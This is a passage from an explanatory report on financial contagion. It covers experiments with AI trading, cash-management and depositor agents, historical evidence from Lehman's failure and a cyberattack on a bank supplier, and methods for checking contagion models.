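Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. Each model played four sessions of eight trading periods in each version of the market. In one version, the price moved a lot after each trade. In the other, it moved little, because the market maker setting it doubted that earlier traders knew anything. The table shows how often participants bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one. The results for individual models come from slides that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented under the same title.

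| | Price moves a lot | Price moves little |
|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 46 percent | 51 percent |
| Average of the four models | 61 percent | 97 percent |
| Lowest model | 37 percent (Claude 3.5) | 89 percent (Nova Pro) |
| Highest model | 98 percent (Llama 3) | 100 percent (the other three) |

The models differed widely, which the averages don't show, and the rise from 61 to 97 percent does not mean that the agents became more independent. Most of them ignored earlier trades. They valued the asset at 70 after a good signal and 30 after a bad one, then compared that value with the price. This always means following the signal if the price stays near 50, but it means selling even after a good signal if the price has risen above 70.

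When the price moved little, herding would have been more profitable in about 37 percent of the models' decisions, but they never herded. Hansen and Lee report that agents did herd when guided to maximize profit, though the prompt also specified when herding was optimal. With that guidance, they herded in 47 percent of decisions and followed their own signals in only 19 percent. Telling a model that it was a professional trader trained to maximize profits had little effect.

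A firm's instructions can therefore turn a model that ignores other traders into one that often follows them. To predict how a bank's trading agent will behave, an analyst has to test it with the bank's own instructions.

Agents that never herd can still act alike. In this experiment the signals are independent, so two traders who always follow their own signals make the same trade 58 percent of the time. If both took their signal from the same news report, they would make the same trade every time. Hansen and Lee deliberately left the effects of shared models to other research.

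They did find a shared error. When they used red for good news and green for bad, Claude 3.5 traded in the wrong direction every time, even though the instructions explained the colors. Changing the colors had little effect on Claude 3.7. A new version of a model can thus remove a shared error, and could presumably introduce one.

### Managing a bank's cash

*AI agents for cash management in payment systems* is a working paper for the Bank for International Settlements, an organization owned by central banks. In it, Aldasoro and Desai (2025) asked OpenAI's o3 model to manage a bank's payments during the day. They ran each of three scenarios ten times.

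In the simplest scenario, the bank has $10, must make two $1 payments, and might have to make an urgent $10 payment in the next period. The agent delayed both small payments in all ten runs. In the second, the bank also expects to receive money, and the agent gave the same answer nine times. In the third, the agent must decide how much cash to set aside when borrowing and delays both have a cost, and it gave the same answer eight times. Key scenarios gave consistent results with the newer GPT-5.

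Aldasoro and Desai call the agent prudent, but it was extremely cautious. It delayed both small payments in all ten runs even when the chance of the urgent payment was only 0.5 percent. Assuming the bank cannot borrow the missing $2, this makes sense only if delaying a dollar of the urgent payment costs at least 40 times as much as delaying a dollar of the others. The prompt gave no such costs.

One bank can be this cautious without much effect on others. If every bank used the same agent, small payments might wait throughout the system, as in the earlier payment games. The prompts would then be wrong about incoming money. The second scenario gives the bank a 90 percent chance of receiving $2, but the sender might be holding it back for the same reason. In the third scenario, the agent set aside less cash when incoming payments were more likely, so agents at many banks might try to hold more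 cash as payments slowed, and slow them further.

The experiment could not test this because it used one agent at a time. *Strategic Interactions of AI Agents in Payment Systems* (Danisman, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has since examined the case of several agents.

### Runs that develop over several rounds

The studies of trading, funds and cash mainly used models from 2024 and 2025. A more recent study, *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (Fu, Xu and Ren, September 2026), tested seven models from six families: GPT, Claude, DeepSeek, GLM, Qwen and MiniMax. It simulated a bank with 15 depositors over 12 rounds. All the depositors in a run used the same model. They could not communicate, but they could see the bank's financial condition from the previous round.

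The bank could survive if depositors stayed, yet it failed in 77 percent of the 35 runs. For four of the seven models, it failed in every run. In a second test, eight lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower as the loans came due, and the borrower defaulted in 83 percent of runs.

These failures look very different from the split decisions in the ECB paper, probably because the agents acted repeatedly. When agents decide only once, those that stay are unaffected by seeing others leave. Over 12 rounds, early withdrawals force the bank to sell assets at a loss, and the remaining depositors see a weaker bank. The design also makes early withdrawals likely. Each agent states a probability of withdrawing, and the simulation uses it to draw the agent's action at random. If all 15 depositors give a probability of only 5 percent, there is a 54 percent chance that at least one withdraws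 in that round.

When depositors could form a coalition whose members agreed to keep their money in the bank and could leave only after giving notice, the failure rate fell from 77 to 26 percent. The coalition worked best when many depositors joined early. The same model can therefore produce a bank run or a stable bank, depending on the rules. The experiment never mixed models within a trial, so it does not show whether mixing them would have helped.

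### Testing whether stress makes agents follow one another more

None of these experiments measures how much the responsiveness λ changes under stress, the quantity most needed for Nagaraj and Lee's model. As of August 2026, Nagaraj and Lee knew of no experiment that had tested whether λ rises.

Fu and colleagues' study appeared a month later and comes close, but it cannot isolate λ. Withdrawals weaken the bank and at the same time reveal something about other depositors, so an agent that leaves may be reacting to either.

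Niu and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, suggests that agents may follow others more when their own information gets worse, since agents that always trust the more reliable source would do so. But the experiment did not vary losses or time pressure.

A direct test would give an agent 100 shares, some private information about the company and a report of how many shares other agents had sold on average. The researcher would set the number in the report at random. This is essential, because agents that react to the same news would otherwise seem to be following one another. The researcher would then repeat the test under stress, for example after the agent's portfolio had lost a fifth of its value or with much less time to decide. The results might look like this:

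| Average sold by others | Agent sells in calm | Agent sells under stress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 20 |
| 50 | 20 | 50 |
| 100 | 30 | 80 |

In calm conditions, the agent sells 20 more shares when the others sell 100 more, so λ is 0.2. Under stress it sells 60 more, so λ is 0.6. The agent also reacts directly to the stress, selling 10 more shares than in calm conditions even when nobody else sells (top row).

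The two effects have very different consequences once agents respond to one another. With sales in place of losses, Nagaraj and Lee's formula gives average sales of 10 / (1 − 0.2) = 12.5 in calm and 20 / (1 − 0.6) = 50 under stress. If λ had stayed at 0.2, sales under stress would be 25. An experiment that recorded only total sales in each condition would not show how much of the increase came from the change in λ. The researcher could also let real agents interact and check whether they sell about as much as the formula predicts.

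The middle row tests for a tipping point, which a single λ cannot represent. If the agent's sales jumped instead of rising steadily, the researcher would have to find the level of others' sales at which they jumped.

Stress can also change how informative other agents' sales are. If the other agents have better information in the stressed version, following them more closely may be sensible. The researcher should therefore keep the accuracy of everyone's information the same at first and vary it in a separate test. Changing losses, time and information one at a time would also show which of them matters.

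A few hundred decisions can be enough. Suppose an agent's sales vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 30 shares, and the report gives 0 in half the runs and 100 in the other half. With 200 decisions in each condition, the standard error of the difference between the two values of λ would be about 0.06, small enough to detect a rise from 0.2 to 0.6 easily. But 200 answers to one prompt show only how a model responds to that prompt, so the researcher would need many scenarios, several current models, and the instructions and tools that firms give their agents.

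## Checking results against real disruptions

An analyst can check a contagion model by giving it the debts and the first failure from a real crisis and comparing its results with what happened. Comparing each step as well as the final total helps reveal errors that cancel out, since a model that underestimates losses on loans and overestimates forced sales may still get the total right. Records from a crisis can often show what failed firms owed, who lost money and who stopped lending, but they are much less useful for working out why.

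### What failed firms owed their creditors

In *Financial Firm Bankruptcy and Contagion*, Helwege and Zhang (2014) studied bankruptcies and cases of severe distress among financial firms from 1980 to 2010 to see whether failing firms brought down the firms they owed money to. They had lists of the main unsecured creditors, whose claims were not covered by collateral, for 88 bankrupt firms. Adding AIG and a failed mortgage lender, American Home Mortgage, brought the number of publicly traded creditors to 287.

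Most of the claims were small relative to the market value of the creditor's shares. In the 88 bankruptcies, the average was about 0.25 percent and the largest about 12 percent. In a fuller set of claims against Lehman, the average for financial firms was 4.7 percent. That average is too high, because many creditors ignored contracts that offset each other. The banks and other firms that AIG owed had more at stake, up to 27 percent of their market value.

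Of the 287 creditors, 21 later went bankrupt or got into serious trouble, on average more than 14 months after the first failure. Helwege and Zhang found no case in which one bankruptcy caused a second that caused a third. Helwege had concluded earlier, in *Financial firm bankruptcy and systemic risk* (2010), that crises tend to reflect similarities in what firms own.

A model with fixed links would have correctly predicted few chains of default in the 2008 financial crisis, but it would have missed much of the crisis. The Reserve Primary Fund, a money-market fund that had to liquidate after Lehman failed, lost less than 1 percent of its value. A loss that small would have little effect on a default calculation, yet investors responded by withdrawing money from other funds.

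The evidence on direct losses has gaps. Helwege and Zhang could not see who owned most of the failed firms' bonds, although they argue that ownership was widely spread. They also compared each claim with the creditor's whole market value, but a bank that had already lost heavily on mortgages might not have survived a further loss of 27 percent. Jorion and Zhang (2009), in *Credit Contagion from Counterparty Risk*, found that creditors with large exposures were more likely to get into trouble later.

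Share prices suggest that trouble also spread between firms with no known debts to each other. Creditors' shares fell by an average of 1.1 percent relative to the market in the five days around a bankruptcy. Around the worst day for a distressed firm, shares of its rivals in the same state fell by 2.9 percent. These figures come from different sets of events, so they do not prove that rivals lose more than creditors. Helwege and Zhang had no creditor lists for most of the distressed firms, so some of the rivals may also have been creditors.

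### How lenders behaved after Lehman

In *Stressed, Not Frozen* (2010), Afonso, Kovner and Schoar studied overnight loans between American banks before and after Lehman's bankruptcy on September 15, 2008. The total amount lent hardly changed, but the money went to different banks. On the day of the bankruptcy, a typical borrower got about 17 percent less than usual. The cuts were larger for big banks with many bad loans, but only by about 1 percent on average.

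If lenders had been hoarding cash, the weakest ones should have cut their lending most. They did not, and large lenders with many bad loans lent to more banks than before. Afonso and colleagues suggest these lenders may have wanted to look healthy. A rule that makes every weak bank stop lending would have been wrong for this market, although the researchers cite a study that did find hoarding in Britain.

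After the government announced its loan to AIG on September 16, the largest banks could again borrow at close to normal rates, while small banks still paid more. Afonso and colleagues infer that lenders had feared the authorities would let big banks fail, and that the rescue reassured them. The rescue also protected banks that AIG owed money, so some of the improvement may have come through their direct links to AIG.

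Other markets fared worse. Many firms borrowed against securities, and Afonso and colleagues cite an estimate that the average discount lenders applied to some of this collateral rose from 25 to 43 percent in two weeks. A firm with $100 of that collateral could then borrow $57 instead of $75, even if it had lost no money.

### A cyberattack on a supplier to banks

In *The Propagation of Cyberattacks Through the Financial System*, Kotidis and Schreft (2023) studied a real attack, lasting several days, on a technology company that connected some American banks to Fedwire. They had confidential payment records and a list of the company's clients, but they did not disclose the company's name or the dates of the attack.

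When the company discovered the attack, it took its systems offline. More than 50 clients could still receive payments but lost their usual way of sending them. Their staff had to enter payments on a website or phone them in, usually no more than three per call. On the first day, 74 percent of clients sent any payments, compared with 93 percent normally, and the total value was 72 percent lower than a week earlier.

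The clients could not switch to a rival supplier because the systems were incompatible and moving a bank's operations is complicated, so no rival was overloaded, unlike in the earlier example where banks moved from model M to model N. In January 2023, an attack on the software company ION similarly forced several banks and brokers to process trades by hand. A bank that relies on AI agents for its payments may no longer have enough staff who can process them by hand.

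To isolate the effect of the attack, Kotidis and Schreft compared clients with other banks that paid the same recipients on the same days. This removes the effect of anything that influenced all banks equally, such as economic news.

| Estimated drop in the value of payments sent | First day | Middle days | Last day |
|---|---|---|---|
| All clients | 46 percent | 20 percent | 18 percent |
| Clients still without service | 46 percent | 21 percent | 46 percent |

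The clients normally sent 0.7 percent of the value on Fedwire, so the first-day drop of 46 percent disrupted about 0.32 percent of all payments by value. Kotidis and Schreft conclude that backup plans prevented more than half of the possible disruption. A simple comparison with the previous week implies a larger drop, with clients sending only 28 percent of their usual value. The 46 percent estimate may be lower because it uses logarithms of the payments between each pair of banks, which would leave out pairs that made no payments that day.

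On the first day, the clients prioritized larger payments in the afternoon and evening, and the Federal Reserve extended Fedwire's hours to give them more time. Kotidis and Schreft also credit the supplier with greatly reducing the disruption on the last day by restoring service to some clients. The table suggests that this effect was smaller than they estimate. In the middle days, when almost no clients had service back, payments were already only about 20 percent below normal. The clients still waiting on the last day had probably coped worst all along.

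In the 2023 draft of *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, a bank's size made no difference to how well it coped. Kotidis and Schreft (2025) report in the journal version that large banks performed better.

The attack also left other banks short of money. About 60 percent of the banks receiving payments normally got some from the clients, and for these banks the clients accounted for 15 percent of incoming payments on average. On the first day, each percentage point of this exposure reduced incoming payments by about 0.7 percent, so a bank with average exposure received roughly 10 percent less. A fixed map would have predicted almost the same shortfall, since 72 percent of 15 percent is about 11 percent. (Kotidis and Schreft sometimes describe the 0.7 percent as a fall in payments from clients alone, but the variable they define covers all incoming payments.)

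These banks responded in ways that a map of the network would not have shown. Small banks with low reserves became more likely to borrow from the Federal Reserve. Some larger banks borrowed from other institutions, and the largest used their own reserves. On the first day, a bank with average exposure reduced its own payments by only about 3.5 percent, passing on about a third of its shortfall.

Kotidis and Schreft conclude that the disruption spread no further, because this drop was not quite statistically significant once they included evening payments. But the estimated drop was about the same size with or without those payments, so a small further effect remains possible.

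Eisenbach and colleagues write that this attack confirmed the key dynamics of their simulated payment attacks. It supports their finding that missing payments leave other banks short, but not their hoarding rule, because the affected banks started paying at the usual time and found money elsewhere. However, the largest American banks were not clients of this supplier, and banks might behave differently if one of them stopped paying.

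### Shared cause or mutual influence

The cyberattack was a natural experiment because it directly hit some banks and not others, which made its effects easier to separate from those of other events. In most crises, everyone receives the same bad news and watches everyone else react to it, so similar behavior could come from a shared cause or from participants influencing one another. Nagaraj and Lee note that this is an instance of a problem the economist Charles Manski described in 1993.

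Suppose thousands of AI agents lose an average of 1 each in calm periods and 2 each under stress. Stress may expose a fault in their shared model that adds 1 to each agent's loss. Alternatively, the agents may ignore one another in calm periods but have a responsiveness of 0.5 under stress. Each agent's loss then rises by half of the others' average loss of 2, which is also 1.

Both explanations predict the same losses, on average and for each agent, so more data of this kind cannot show which is right. They call for different remedies, though, because using several models would help only against the shared fault.

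An experiment could show whether a shared fault or mutual influence causes the losses. The analyst could randomly choose some agents and stop them from seeing what the others do. If the cause is a shared fault, these agents will still lose 2 under stress, but if it is mutual influence, they will lose only 1. An outage that cut off some agents by chance could serve the same purpose, as long as it did not also change what news they received or what they could do.

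Helwege and Zhang's evidence on rivals has this problem too. When a bank's shares fall after a competitor gets into trouble, investors may have learned something about property loans that both banks hold, or they may be selling because others are. Leaving out known creditors removes direct losses on lending to the competitor as an explanation, but it does not distinguish between the other two.

### Comparing two estimates

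Even without an experiment, an analyst can look for signs that a model leaves something out. Nagaraj and Lee propose estimating the risk from a group of agents in two ways and comparing the results. The bottom-up estimate starts with what each agent could do and how well its controls work. The top-down estimate uses a statistical formula based on a few indicators, such as how many agents share a model and how long they act without a human check. Bank supervisors similarly compare detailed stress tests with CLASS, a simpler statistical model.

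Across many situations, the variation in the bottom-up estimate splits into two parts:

total variation = variation the indicators explain + variation they leave unexplained

The unexplained part is zero only if the indicators capture everything that affects the bottom-up estimate. In Nagaraj and Lee's simulation, the indicators explained 95 percent of the variation when nothing was missing, but only 53 percent when the researchers added a hidden source of risk.

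The two estimates can agree perfectly even though both leave out panic selling. This can happen when the bottom-up estimate leaves it out and the analyst fits the formula to that estimate's results. Nagaraj and Lee therefore go too far in saying that agreement certifies that the indicators capture the risk, because their proof assumes the bottom-up estimate is correct.

The comparison is more useful if the analyst fits the formula to actual losses, as Nagaraj and Lee recommend. Suppose the bottom-up model predicts a loss of 20 in a bad month and the formula predicts 50. The gap of 30 is a rough measure of what the bottom-up model omits, which could be a shared fault, a missing link or agents reacting to one another. Some of the gap may also be error in the formula.

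Nagaraj and Lee suggest testing for reactions by adding an indicator of how freely agents can message each other and comparing many groups of agents. Any extra indicator will improve the fit to data the analyst has already used, so the test is whether it improves predictions for new data. An improvement is evidence of mutual influence, but the lack of one may only mean that the indicator was too crude.

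### What an analysis should report

A reader can judge a contagion analysis much more easily if it includes:

- the date of the map, and which links come from records and which are estimates
- the starting shock, how long it lasts, and what fallbacks participants have
- results with all responses switched off, with each response added separately, and with all of them together, using the same debts and shock each time
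- the range of results when cutoffs and other uncertain numbers change
- separate figures for failures, missing payments and final losses, and who bears those losses
- which responses researchers have observed in a real disruption or an experiment, and which the analyst assumed
- how the results compare with a past event or a second estimate, including any gap that the analyst cannot explain
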